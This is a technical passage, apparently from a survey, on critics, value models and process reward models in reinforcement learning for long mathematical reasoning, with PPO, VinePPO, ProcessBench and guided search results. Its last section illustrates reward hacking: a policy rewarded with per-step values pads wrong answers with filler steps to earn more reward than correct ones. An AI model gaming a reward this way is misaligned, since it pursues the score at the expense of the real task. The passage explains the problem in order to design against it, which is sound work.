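The usual setting of $\lambda = 0.95$ comes from simulated robots and Atari games, where rewards accumulate throughout an episode and returns are noisy. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) argues that this setting works poorly for long reasoning, because the only reward arrives at the last token and reaches a token $n$ steps earlier with weight $\lambda^n$. *VAPO* (2025), which describes a training recipe from ByteDance, gives this weight as $0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$ for a token 100 steps before the end. The estimated advantages for most of a long answer therefore consist almost entirely of changes in the critic's predictions.

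Yuan and colleagues propose training the critic with $\lambda = 1$, the Monte Carlo target, and the policy with a lower $\lambda$. They argue that regression tolerates noisy targets better than a policy update does. With the critic's $\lambda$ at 1, they trained a 32-billion-parameter model and tested it on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). It solved 34.3% of them with a policy $\lambda$ of 0.9, 41.3% with 0.95, 41.9% with 0.99 and 29.4% with 1.

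They also claim that using an arbitrary value function in this way adds no bias to the policy gradient. Their derivation shows only that the baseline term $V(s_t)$ adds no bias. The later predictions $V(s_{t+k})$ remain in the gradient and depend on the action, so an inaccurate critic still biases the update when the policy's $\lambda$ is below 1.

A fixed $\lambda$ also treats short and long answers differently. *VAPO* sets it separately for each answer, by requiring the weights $1 + \lambda + \lambda^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\lambda)$ to add up to a fixed multiple $\alpha$ of the answer's length $L$:

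$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha L}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, $\lambda$ is 0.98 for 100 tokens and 0.9998 for 10,000. In both cases, the weight on the full observed return at the first token is about $e^{-1/\alpha}$, or 0.14. Wei and colleagues calculate that this weight would be 0.51 for $\alpha = 1.5$ and 0.000045 for $\alpha = 0.1$.

Small differences in $\lambda$ near 1 matter for long answers. Venkatraman and colleagues compared $\lambda = 1$ with $\lambda = 0.999888$, which leaves the final reward 40% of its weight after 8,192 tokens. The lower value clearly improved the policy's reward, although they ran only two random seeds. Many earlier comparisons tried only 1 and values such as 0.95, so they would have missed this range.

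### Testing critics against fresh attempts

We can measure a language model's true value at any point in an answer to a closed question by having the policy finish the partial answer many times and counting the successes. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) used this method in *VinePPO* to check a PPO critic. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics and estimated the true value at each reasoning step from 256 continuations.

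By the end of training, about 65% of the critic's predictions were within 0.05 of this reference. Given five possible next steps from the same point, the critic picked the best one at close to the chance rate for most of training. Its errors grew toward the end of an answer, where the outcome should be easier to predict. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that the critic had memorized typical openings and generalized poorly to later steps, which vary more.

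VinePPO instead drops the critic and estimates each value by averaging the results of nine fresh continuations. Between 70% and 90% of these estimates were within 0.05 of the reference. Each result is 0 or 1, so the average is always a multiple of 1/9, and no multiple of 1/9 is within 0.05 of 0.5. The large share of close estimates therefore suggests that at most steps the policy was already almost certain to succeed or to fail. At steps where the outcome is still uncertain, nine continuations give a noisy but unbiased estimate.

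The better estimates also led to better policies. VinePPO scored higher than PPO on both test sets and at both model sizes, even though Kazemnejad and colleagues had tuned the shared settings for PPO. Each VinePPO iteration took up to twice as long as a PPO iteration for the 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long for the 1.1-billion-parameter one, but VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in two-thirds of the total time for the larger model and one-third for the smaller. The extra continuations need more computation as answers get longer, so these time savings may not hold for answers of tens of thousands of tokens.

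### Flat predictions within an answer

The PPO critics in the VinePPO study were well trained by the usual measure, *explained variance*, which is 1 minus the variance of the prediction errors divided by the variance of the returns. They scored between 0.7 and 0.9. But a critic can score well even if it predicts the same value at every step of an answer. Suppose half the answers are to the easy prompt and half to the hard one, and a critic always predicts 0.9 for the easy prompt and 0.1 for the hard one. The returns have variance 0.25 and the errors 0.09, so the explained variance is $1 - 0.09/0.25 = 0.64$.

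Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, found that real critics come close to this pattern, which they call *value flattening*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics, took 64 of its answers, and measured the value at 19 points in each answer by sampling 128 to 256 continuations from each point. The measured values often jumped between neighbouring points, while the critic's predictions barely moved and sometimes moved the wrong way. As PPO training went on, the critic's average prediction for an answer became better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but its predictions varied less within each answer.

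The harm from a flat critic depends on $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$, it adds noise to the update but doesn't bias it. For example, the ending that follows a good opening is right half the time. With the single-weight policy from the discussion of baselines, the update for that ending averages 0.25 whether the baseline is the exact value of 0.5 or a flat 0.1, but its standard deviation is 0 with the exact value and 0.2 with the flat one. A critic that is correct about the prompt and flat afterwards is therefore no better as a baseline than the average reward of a group of answers.

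A flat critic, which predicts nearly the same value at every token, is worse when $\lambda < 1$ than when $\lambda = 1$. Its residuals are close to zero everywhere except at the last token, and with $\lambda = 0.95$, a token 100 steps earlier receives only 0.6% of that last residual.

#### Why critics flatten

Li and colleagues give two causes. The first is that the Monte Carlo target is the same number $R$ at all $T$ tokens of an answer. If $v_t$ is the prediction at token $t$ and $\bar{v}$ is the average prediction, the loss for that answer splits into two parts:

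$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - R)^2 = (\bar{v} - R)^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - \bar{v})^2.$$

The second part penalizes any variation in the critic's predictions within an answer. Suppose a good opening leads to a wrong ending, and the critic correctly predicts values of 0.1 at the prompt and 0.5 after the opening. The loss is $0.3^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.13$, whereas a flat prediction of 0.3 would have a loss of 0.09.

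This can't be the whole explanation, because the exact values have a lower loss than a flat prediction of 0.1 when averaged over all answers to the hard prompt (0.07 against 0.09). With enough data and a flexible enough network, minimising the loss would therefore push predictions towards the exact values. The penalty matters because a critic is trained on only a few answers to each prompt.

The second cause is that training on every token repeats nearly the same update many times, which makes the critic's predictions more alike. Neighbouring states differ by one token, so the critic represents them similarly, and they change its weights in similar ways. Li and colleagues also trained critics on a simulated maze and found that the predictions became smoother and less accurate as the maze grew.

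#### Training on fewer tokens

To address this, they apply the critic's loss only at 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through an answer, and also at 95% for long answers. The critic still makes a prediction at every token.

| | PPO | PPO with the sparse critic loss |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4 billion parameters | 37.6% | 45.6% |
| Mathematics, 8 billion parameters | 48.5% | 50.5% |
| Other reasoning, 4 billion parameters | 52.0% | 59.3% |
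| Other reasoning, 8 billion parameters | 64.4% | 66.4% |

In the smaller model, the critic's squared error fell by 36% at 30% of the way through the answer, by 11% at 60%, and by 21% at 90%. The new critic trains at these points, so the improvement may be smaller elsewhere. However, its predictions also followed the measured values more closely throughout the six answers that the paper plots.

Accuracy depended on where the points were placed. Points at 20%, 50% and 80% of the answer gave 44.7% on mathematics. Three random points gave 36.6%, slightly below ordinary PPO, though they reduce the number of penalized predictions just as much. Using 16 or 64 points removed most of the gain in training reward. Without the extra point near the end of long answers, accuracy fell by only 1.5 percentage points, but repetitive output rose from 1% to 18%. The results therefore point more to spacing and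 coverage of the end of the answer than to the variance penalty as the main cause.

### Starting the critic from a reward model

OpenAI initialized InstructGPT's critic from its reward model, and many developers did the same. Yuan and colleagues found that this initialization can make training fail on tasks that require long reasoning. When they ran standard PPO with a verifier's reward, answers quickly became shorter and accuracy dropped, even though the reward did not depend on length.

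They traced the problem to the critic's starting weights. A reward model learns to score only the last token of a finished answer, and it tends to give earlier tokens lower scores because the answer is still incomplete. A critic that starts from these weights therefore predicts higher values as the answer goes on, which makes the residuals positive whatever the policy writes. GAE sums the residuals from each token onward, so early tokens get the largest false advantages. Training then makes the early tokens more likely, and answers get shorter. If the reward model was trained on comparisons, its scores also include an arbitrary offset for each prompt and need not match the scale of the return.

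The repair is to train the critic before the policy starts to change. The policy stays frozen and generates answers, and the critic learns from their full returns. After this, answer lengths no longer collapsed. With answers limited to about 8,000 tokens, AIME accuracy was as follows:

| Training method | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 5.6% |
| With critic pretraining | 29.4% |
| With critic pretraining and separate lambdas | 41.9% |

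The table probably overstates the effect of pretraining alone. The paper reports the same 29.4% for a run with both lambdas at 1, and that run also matches the pretraining run on a second benchmark. If they are the same run, the first increase combines the effects of pretraining and of changing $\lambda$ from 0.95 to 1.

Longer pretraining is not always better. After 100 steps of policy training, accuracy was 20.6% with 50 pretraining steps, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. Yuan and colleagues attribute the drop at 150 to overfitting. A critic that doesn't start from a reward model may need less pretraining. Venkatraman and colleagues start theirs from a copy of the policy with a new output layer and pretrain it for only 20 steps, and Qi and colleagues saw no benefit from a warm-up on a small dataset.

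### Bounding the critic and keeping the scale of advantages

Qi and colleagues looked for other sources of instability by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems. They chose problems the model could already sometimes solve, so a sound method should reach nearly 100% reward. Standard PPO collapsed even at $\lambda = 1$. A variant that limits the change in each sampled token's probability, instead of the ratio between its new and old probability, was stable at $\lambda = 1$ but unstable at $\lambda = 0.99$, where the critic's errors could bias the updates.

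One cause was that the critic predicted success probabilities below 0 and above 1. Its output layer is linear, so nothing prevents this. Qi and colleagues pass the raw output $z$ through a function that keeps the prediction within the range of possible rewards:

$$V = R_{\min} + (R_{\max} - R_{\min})\left(\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{\pi}\arctan z\right).$$

This stabilized training, and switching the critic from the bootstrapped target to the Monte Carlo target improved it further. With the bootstrapped target, explained variance rose almost to 1 while the policy's training was still unstable. That target includes the critic's own earlier predictions, which it can easily reproduce whether or not they are right. Explained variance is therefore informative only when computed against observed returns.

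The last change was to stop rescaling advantages. Many PPO implementations divide them by their standard deviation in each batch. As the policy approaches 100% success, the true advantages shrink toward zero and the updates should shrink with them, but the division enlarges the remaining estimates, which are mostly noise. Removing the division barely changed the training reward and improved accuracy on new problems.

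Qi and colleagues tested these changes on a larger scale against a critic that already used separate lambdas and the length-adaptive formula. Their recipe differed only in its bounded output and unscaled advantages. It did better on a set of 40,300 problems and with two 30-billion-parameter models. On one of those models, the older recipe stopped improving on AIME after the first 100 steps.

### Critics with privileged information

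A critic has to predict whether a partial solution will lead to the right answer, often without access to that answer. But developers use the critic only during training, so they can give it information that the policy won't have. Venkatraman and colleagues call such a critic a *privileged value function*.

#### When the gradient stays unbiased

Let $z$ be the extra information. The baseline $b(s_t, z)$ leaves the average update unchanged if $z$ is independent of the next token $a_t$, given the state $s_t$. The expectation then splits into a product, and the second factor is zero:

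$$\mathbb{E}\big[b(s_t,z)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \,\big|\, s_t\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[b(s_t,z) \,\big|\, s_t\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \,\big|\, s_t\big] = 0.$$

A reference answer, a worked solution or a grading rubric meets this condition, because it exists before the policy writes anything. Other answers to the same prompt and their rewards also meet it, if the policy sampled those answers independently. The later tokens of the answer being evaluated, its reward and any later feedback on it do not, because they can depend on $a_t$. If the critic took that answer's reward as an input, for example, it could predict the return perfectly, so every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing.

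The condition also requires the critic to make its predictions for an answer before it trains on that answer's reward. Otherwise, the reward could influence the baseline through the critic's weights.

All this guarantees an unbiased update only at $\lambda = 1$. With a lower $\lambda$, an inaccurate privileged critic causes bias like any other.

A reference answer that depends only on the prompt does not change the expected return, so in theory it adds nothing. It helps in practice because the critic can evaluate an attempt without having to solve the problem.

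#### Measured effects

Venkatraman and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with $\lambda = 1$, so a better critic could help only by making the updates less noisy. They gave the critic the reference answer for short reasoning puzzles, the completed grid for Sudoku, and three other answers with their rewards for a task about predicting a program's inputs or outputs. On all three, the critic with this extra information explained more of the variance in returns than an ordinary critic, and the policy trained with it earned a higher reward. The gain was largest on Sudoku, where an ordinary critic must solve much of the puzzle to predict whether a partly filled grid can still be completed.

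The privileged and ordinary critics used the same computing power, so the comparison between them is fair. Training with a group average used two to four eight-GPU machines, and training with either critic used two more. Each result is an average over two or three runs.

The same paper proposes TETHER, a simpler safeguard against an unreliable critic. It uses the baseline $(1-\rho)\,b + \rho V$, where $b$ is the average reward of the other answers in the group and $V$ is the critic's prediction. The weight $\rho$ starts at 0 and then tracks the value that best predicted returns in earlier batches. TETHER beat the ordinary critic on all four tasks tested, but on Sudoku it did worse than the group average alone.

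Qi and colleagues found that the benefit of privileged information depends on the data. In their experiment with 1,460 problems, giving the critic the reference answers sped up training, but accuracy on new problems peaked earlier and then fell. With 40,300 problems, the answers improved both training and AIME accuracy. Official solutions helped modestly, even though only 7,300 of those problems had one. In a third experiment, a language model graded open-ended answers against rubrics. Giving the critic those rubrics raised its explained variance but did not improve the policy.

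## Scores for unfinished answers: correct so far, or likely to succeed

Critics and many outcome reward models score every partial answer, as do *process reward models*, which score each step of the reasoning. All three can share the same architecture and produce numbers between 0 and 1. But a score of 0.3 halfway through an answer might mean that the reasoning so far probably contains a mistake, or that a particular policy would finish the answer correctly 30% of the time.

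### Where rewards and values coincide

The expected return of a finished answer is its reward, as in the bandit description, so rewards and values can differ only while the answer is incomplete.

Outcome reward models usually make a prediction at every token. Lambert's *Reward Modeling* traces this design to a 2021 paper on grade-school mathematics, which called such models verifiers. Training uses the loss given earlier for right-or-wrong labels, averaged over all the answer's tokens.

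Suppose a share $q$ of the training answers that begin with a certain partial answer turn out correct. For a prediction $p$, the average loss at that point is $-[q\log p + (1-q)\log(1-p)]$, which is smallest at $p = q$. The model therefore learns the success rate of the policy that wrote the data. If our example policy wrote the answers to the hard prompt, the best predictions are its exact values, which are 0.1 before the first token, 0.5 after a good opening and 0 after a bad one. If the data came from a policy that correctly finishes 90% of good openings, the best prediction after a good opening would be 0.9.

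The predictions also depend on how the training answers are selected. Outcome models often train on one right and one wrong answer per prompt. The best prediction before the first token is then 0.5 for both the easy prompt and the hard prompt, so the model learns nothing about difficulty. After a good opening to the hard prompt, the best prediction is 0.9, instead of the 0.5 it would be without this selection, because every right answer has a good opening but only one in nine wrong answers does.

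Lambert distinguishes outcome models from value functions by how they are trained. Outcome models learn offline from fixed labels, while value functions learn from the current policy's answers and are used to compute advantages. Both estimate some policy's success rate, so the difference is in how they are updated and used. Lambert also describes the outcome model as predicting whether each token is correct, but every token gets the final answer's label, so the loss doesn't measure whether that token was itself a mistake.

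### Turning a preference model into a value function

A Bradley-Terry reward model normally trains only on its output at the last token, so its earlier outputs have no particular meaning. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trains them to predict the final score. Let $r_k$ be the output after token $k$ and $r_K$ the score of the finished answer. The method, temporally coherent reward modeling, adds two terms to the Bradley-Terry loss:

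$$L_{\text{lookahead}} = \sum_{k<K}\big(r_k - \text{sg}[r_K]\big)^2, \qquad L_{\text{smooth}} = \sum_{k<K}\big(r_k - \text{sg}[r_{k+1}]\big)^2.$$

The "stop-gradient" sg makes the quantity in brackets a constant during training, so earlier outputs move toward later ones and not the reverse. The lookahead term has the form of a critic's Monte Carlo target, and the smoothness term has the form of its bootstrapped target. In both cases, the best possible $r_k$ is the average final score over the ways the answer might continue. However, a critic learns from external rewards, while these targets come from the model's own final score, so if that score is wrong, training moves the earlier outputs toward the wrong value.

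Nikulkov tested the models by asking which of two answers was better, given either the whole answers or only the first half of each.

| Starting model | First half, standard | First half, with added terms | Whole answer, standard | Whole answer, with added terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 48.0% | 63.5% | 83.9% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 52.0% | 74.3% | 90.3% | 90.4% |
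| Qwen3, 32 billion | 60.1% | 88.9% | 93.5% | 93.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 51.1% | 84.7% | 92.6% | 92.5% |

Halfway through an answer, most ordinary reward models do little better than chance, so they are not value functions, despite the paper's title. The added terms make them much more like value functions, with almost no loss of final accuracy. The size of the gain depends on the data. On an older dataset about helpful and harmless answers, the Llama model reached only 66.1% accuracy at the halfway point and 72.5% at the end.

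In one example, the task is to list the first ten Fibonacci numbers. The answer has 10 in place of 8, and the score drops sharply at that token, then partly recovers as the later numbers turn out to be correct. The recovery makes sense if the score predicts how good the whole answer will be, but a score that recorded whether the answer contained an error would stay low.

#### One network as reward model and critic

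In PPO, the coherent model can supply both the reward and the critic's predictions. Nikulkov trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with a frozen coherent model in both roles. Peak GPU memory fell from 75.1 to 54.8 gigabytes (27%), and the time per training step fell from 66.4 to 54.1 seconds (19%). A separate reward model gave the policy's answers comparable scores.

A variant with a small trainable adapter for the critic saved as much memory but took 2% longer per step. It was the only variant whose answers were compared directly with those of standard PPO. A language-model judge preferred the variant's answers 33.7% of the time and standard PPO's 34.3% of the time. This near-equal result does not cover the variant that saved time.

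The setup favoured a frozen critic. Nikulkov used $\lambda = 1$, where an inaccurate critic adds noise but no bias. The penalty for drifting from the reference model was in the policy's loss, not the reward, so the critic did not have to predict it. The shared network also helps with the arbitrary offset that a preference model gives each prompt, because the offset appears in both the final score and the prediction and cancels when the algorithm subtracts one from the other.

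#### How close to a true expectation

The intermediate scores are only approximately expected final scores. If they were exact, the remaining change in the score would be uncorrelated with the current score. Nikulkov found a positive correlation, which means that high scores tended to rise further and low scores to fall further, so the scores had responded too weakly to the tokens so far. The scores also start too low for answers that turn out to be preferred and too high for rejected ones, but exact expectations would do the same, because the first tokens give only partial information about the rest.

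The expectation also depends on how the rest of the answer is generated. Here the continuations come from the training data, whereas in PPO they come from a policy that changes during training. Nikulkov saw no loss of quality from freezing the model, but the policy trained for one pass over its prompts, with answers of at most 1,024 tokens. A longer run could move the policy further from the data.

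### Two meanings of a step score

For process reward models, researchers use one name for two quantities. Some define the score of step $t$ as the probability that the step is correct. Others define it as

$$q_t = P(\text{final answer is right} \mid x, \text{steps } 1 \text{ to } t),$$

where some policy writes the remaining steps. This $q_t$ is the value of the partial answer. It is also the action value of the step just taken.

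*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) scores each step by whether it is correct, and notes that other work uses the probability of success. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) uses that probability. *Reasoning Language Models* (2025) proposes using "reward model" for a model that scores the step itself and "value model" for one that predicts the outcome. *AgentPRM* (2025) uses the action value for models that act in an environment, arguing that a good score should reflect how far a decision advances the goal.

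To see how the meanings separate, take the task of adding the numbers from 1 to 100. The success rates below are invented.

| First step | Correct? | Weak solver's success rate | Strong solver's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on; each pair makes 101 | yes | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Pair 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on; each pair makes 100 | no | 0 | 0.8 |
| 1 + 2 = 3, and 3 + 3 = 6 | yes | 0.1 | 0.9 |

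The claim that each pair adds up to 100 is wrong, but a strong solver usually notices the mistake and recovers. Adding the numbers one at a time is correct, but it leaves 97 more additions, and the weak solver nearly always gets one of them wrong. A score for correctness should be low for the wrong pairing and high for the slow addition, whichever solver continues. A score for likely success should be slightly higher for the slow addition than for the wrong pairing with either solver, but its values depend heavily on the solver.

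Which meaning is better depends on how the score will be used. Finding the mistake in a proof requires a score for correctness, while deciding which partial answer a particular model should continue requires that model's chance of success from each one. Correctness is also ambiguous after a mistake, because a later step can follow validly from a false result. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* avoids this ambiguity by labelling only the position of the first error.

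### What labels from rollouts teach

Human labels for every step are expensive, so a common substitute is to have a solver write several *rollouts*, or fresh continuations, from each step, as in VinePPO. The step's soft label is the share of rollouts that reach the correct answer, and its hard label is 1 if any rollout does and 0 otherwise.

Both labels measure the solver's success. With eight rollouts that each succeed with probability $q$, a step gets the hard label 1 with probability $1-(1-q)^8$. For the weak solver's slow addition, with $q = 0.1$, this is 57%, so a correct step that seldom leads to success still often gets a 1. For the strong solver's wrong pairing, with $q = 0.8$, it is almost 100%, so nearly every mistake that the solver can repair also gets a 1.

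Rollout labels are also noisy, most of all at intermediate success rates. With eight rollouts, the soft label has a standard deviation of 0.18 at $q = 0.5$. In *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Structural Prior Injection*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the scorer to predict a distribution over the possible numbers of successful rollouts. This improved accuracy by about one to two points when the scorer selected answers or guided a search. More rollouts would also reduce the noise, but the label would still estimate $q$ rather than whether the answer is correct so far.

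#### The Qwen team's comparison

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem while building process reward models for Alibaba's Qwen models. They wanted the reward models to detect wrong steps, but they report in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that those trained on rollout labels did this poorly.

One test was *ProcessBench*, in which a model receives a mathematical solution and must identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions, so a model that always gives the same verdict scores poorly. In the other test, best-of-8, the process reward model picks one of eight finished solutions and is scored only on whether the final answer is correct.

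| Source of the step labels | Training solutions | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight rollouts per step | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A 72-billion-parameter language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The rollouts and the judge labelled the same solutions, so the 6.4-point gap between them on ProcessBench comes from the labels. The human labels cover a different set of solutions, so their lead is less well controlled, but it is more striking because that set is smaller.

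The detailed results are consistent with the rollout-trained model having learned to predict success. On grade-school problems, where a correct step usually leads to a right answer, it had the highest F1 of the three models. On the hardest problems, it recognized only 54% of flawless solutions, compared with 95% for the judge-trained model. A correct step in a very hard problem often has a low chance of leading to a right answer, so a model that predicts success would give it a low score.

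Best-of-8 ranks the three models in the opposite order, although the differences are small and simple majority voting, at 66.2%, beat all three. Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to solutions that reach a right answer through wrong steps. Best-of-8 counts these solutions as successes, which favors a model that overlooks the errors. ProcessBench contains 259 of them among its hardest problems. A model trained on Math-Shepherd, a public set of rollout labels, found the error in 1.2% of these solutions, compared with 28.2% for the model trained on human labels.

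To fix this, they kept a solution only if the rollouts and the judge agreed on where the first error was. This removed about 60% of the 860,000 solutions, yet a model trained on the rest did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels. After this filtering, hard labels worked much better than soft ones. We should expect this if the goal is correctness, since a soft label of 0.4 for a correct step penalizes that step for the solver's later failures.

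#### Cleaning the labels

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, compared hard rollout labels with human ones. The two agreed on only 61% to 67% of steps, depending on the solver. A larger solver did not help. Labels from a general model with 32 billion parameters agreed with the annotators on 63.1% of steps, compared with 65.5% for a mathematical model with 1.5 billion.

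They then handled the two kinds of error separately. For wrong steps that the solver later repairs, they used a judge model to read each successful rollout and discard it if it explicitly corrected the step in question. They could not filter rollouts this way for correct steps after which the solver fails, because a failed rollout does not show which step was at fault. For these, they trained a process reward model, used its scores to replace the labels it strongly disagreed with, and trained again.

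The table shows these results alongside those of Nikulkov's coherent model, which was trained without step labels. All the models have 7 or 8 billion parameters.

| Training signal | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|
| Rollout labels, 128,000 solutions | 30.4 |
| The same, without rollouts that repair the step | 44.3 |
| The same, with repeated relabelling | 57.4 |
| Right or wrong final answers only, coherent model | 44.9 |
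| Rollout labels that agree with a judge, 1.5 million solutions | 73.5 |

Repairing the mistakes raised the score from 30.4 to 44.3, which shows how much harm they did. The coherent model flags an error when its predicted score falls. This works to some extent because mistakes usually reduce the chance of success, but a correct step toward a dead end reduces it too. The model scored 44.9, only slightly better than the 43.2 of an earlier method that also used final answers alone. A version trained on general preference data scored 23.7.

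In Xie and colleagues' experiments, unlike the Qwen team's, better error detection also improved selection. Their three models reached 71.5%, 74.7% and 75.9% in a best-of-8 test, compared with 75.8% for majority voting. But Xie and colleagues averaged each solution's step scores, which may have disadvantaged the rollout-trained model.

### Choosing among finished answers

The simplest use of a score at answer time is best-of-$N$. It scores complete answers, so no forecast is necessary, and a reward model is enough.

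The right way to combine a process reward model's step scores into one number depends on what the scores mean. If each score is the probability that a step is correct, it makes sense to use their product or minimum, since one wrong step makes a proof invalid. If each score is the solution's chance of success after that step, the last score already takes the whole solution into account. For example, a solution with scores of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 has ended well, but taking the minimum would penalize it because the problem was hard at the start.

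Zhang and colleagues report that the last score worked best for their models trained on rollout labels, while the product or minimum worked best for models trained on judge or human labels. The pattern is less clear in other models. For one public model trained on rollout labels, the last score, the product and the minimum gave 64.1%, 64.2% and 64.5%.

For questions with a short final answer, voting is a strong alternative to best-of-$N$. Majority voting picks the most common final answer, while weighted voting adds up the scores of the solutions that reach each answer and picks the highest total. Suppose four solutions end in answer A with a score of 0.2 each, two end in B with 0.6 each, and one ends in C with 0.9. Majority voting picks A, weighted voting picks B with a total of 1.2, and best-of-$N$ picks C. Unlike best-of-$N$, weighted voting is sensitive to a prompt's offset. If we add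 10 to every score, weighted voting picks A, because the number of votes now matters more than the differences in score. Weighted voting therefore works better with the probabilities from outcome models and value models than with the raw scores of a preference model.

A scorer also has to improve results enough to justify its cost. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) counted every model call toward the budget, including the calls that select an answer. A language-model judge produced 186 correct submissions and majority voting produced 182 from the same sets of mathematical solutions, but voting cost 12% to 21% less. The over-optimization experiments also found that more candidates do not always help, and *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes the same in its review of the theory.

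### Steering a search

A scorer can also guide a search while the model is writing. The model proposes several continuations of a partial answer, and the search keeps the ones with the highest scores. These scores should reflect how good the finished answer is likely to be, so in theory the scorer should be a value function.

In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a value model for long mathematical reasoning. Models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters wrote 14 solutions to each of about 45,000 problems. The researchers cut each solution at four random points, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model completed it once from each point. A value model of the same size then learned to predict, at every token of these completions, whether the result would be right, wrong or unfinished. It therefore estimates how often the 1.5-billion-parameter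 model would succeed, even when a larger model wrote the partial solution. The method does not require dividing solutions into steps, and one completion per cut is enough because the network averages over many similar cases.

The search extends each partial answer with two alternative blocks of up to 4,096 tokens, keeps half of all the candidates, and repeats. Weighted voting then picks the final answer. Wang and colleagues compared this search with weighted voting over unguided answers, using the 1.5-billion-parameter model on four high-school competitions. Each method had a budget of 256 generations. Scoring the blocks added less than 1% to the computation.

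| Scorer | Weighted voting | Search, then weighted voting |
|---|---|---|
| Value model, 1.5 billion parameters | 43.2% | 45.7% |
| Bradley-Terry model, 1.5 billion | 40.6% | 42.3% |
| Process model with rollout labels, 7 billion | 41.2% | 41.6% |
| Process model with step-correctness labels, 7 billion | 39.8% | 40.2% |
| None (majority voting) | 39.7% | |

The fairest comparison is between the value model and the Bradley-Terry model, which are the same size and were trained on the same dataset. The value model leads by 3.4 points with search and by 2.6 points when both models only weight the votes for finished answers, so most of its advantage does not come from steering the search. The Bradley-Terry model also gained from search, although it was trained only on finished answers. The two process models were trained on much shorter solutions, and Wang and colleagues suspect that long reasoning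 was too different from that training data. The process models' poor results are therefore weak evidence about whether search works better with scores for correctness so far or for likely success.

Other tests also suggest that the value model's guidance helps. Choosing blocks at random, with everything else unchanged, lowered accuracy at every budget. The guided answers were also 12% shorter on average. The unguided model often ran out of space before finishing. The value model treats unfinished answers as failures, so part of the gain may come from avoiding them. Search brought no benefit when best-of-$N$, rather than a vote, picked the final answer.

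Guided search's advantage over majority voting shrank when the value model guided stronger models. With a 7-billion-parameter model and 128 generations, guided search reached 56.4% and majority voting 50.5%. With 14 billion parameters and 64 generations, the figures were 61.0% and 59.6%, and guided search was 7 points worse on one of the four competitions. The value model was still predicting the success of a much weaker model.

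#### Search with scores for correctness

Search has done less well with process models that score correctness. Zhang and colleagues had a model propose eight candidates for each step and kept the one their 72-billion-parameter process model scored highest. This method reached 66.6%, while best-of-8 with an outcome-level reward model of the same size reached 66.5% with a similar number of generated tokens. The researchers note that the step most likely to be correct may not lead to the right answer, and suggest using value models for search.

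Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, tested the 7-billion-parameter process model from the same team on 23 mathematics benchmarks. Best-of-8 reached 72.7%. The most accurate search method, which keeps several partial solutions at each step, reached 71.9% and generated considerably more tokens. The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. A method that always expanded the highest-scoring partial solution fell to 46.0%. At least one of the eight answers was right 79.8% of the time, so the model sometimes gave a wrong answer the highest score when a right one was available.

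They conclude that the process model estimates value poorly, especially early in a solution. The correlation between its scores and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end and 0.37 ten steps earlier. But some decline is unavoidable. In our hard-prompt example, after the opening, even the exact values have a correlation of only 0.67 with the outcome, because whether a good opening leads to a correct answer still depends on chance. The stronger evidence is that drawing 20 candidates per step instead of 6 did not improve accuracy, as it should with a good value function.

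Search also gives the scorer's errors more chances to do harm. If eight candidate steps are equally good and the scoring errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest score will be too high by 0.14 on average. Best-of-8 makes such a choice once per problem, while a search through a 20-step solution makes it 20 times, and each choice determines which candidates come next. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) therefore treats each score as uncertain and searches for steps that would still score well under the worst plausible scoring errors.

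## What happens when a value is used as a reward

A verifier scores only the finished answer, so most steps of a long answer earn no immediate reward. Scores from a value model or a process reward model can be added to the reward after every step to try to speed up training. But a value already includes the reward expected later, so an agent that receives values as rewards gets credit for the same success several times. It can also get credit for a success it never achieves.

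In the earlier example, the policy's chance of success on the hard prompt is 0.1 at the start and 0.5 after a good opening. Suppose the policy can also write filler steps, such as restating the problem, that leave the chance at 0.5. The table compares two possible rewards for each step: the value after the step and the change in value that the step causes.

| Answer | True reward | Sum of values | Sum of changes in value |
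|---|---|---|---|
| Good opening, right ending | 1 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Good opening, wrong ending | 0 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Good opening, ten filler steps, wrong ending | 0 | 5.5 | −0.1 |
| Bad opening, wrong ending | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |

If the reward at each step is the value itself, a wrong answer padded with filler can earn more total reward than a right answer, because each filler step adds its value to the total. If the reward is instead the change in value, the total is always the true reward minus the value of the prompt (here 0.1), so filler earns nothing.

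### Why the changes cancel

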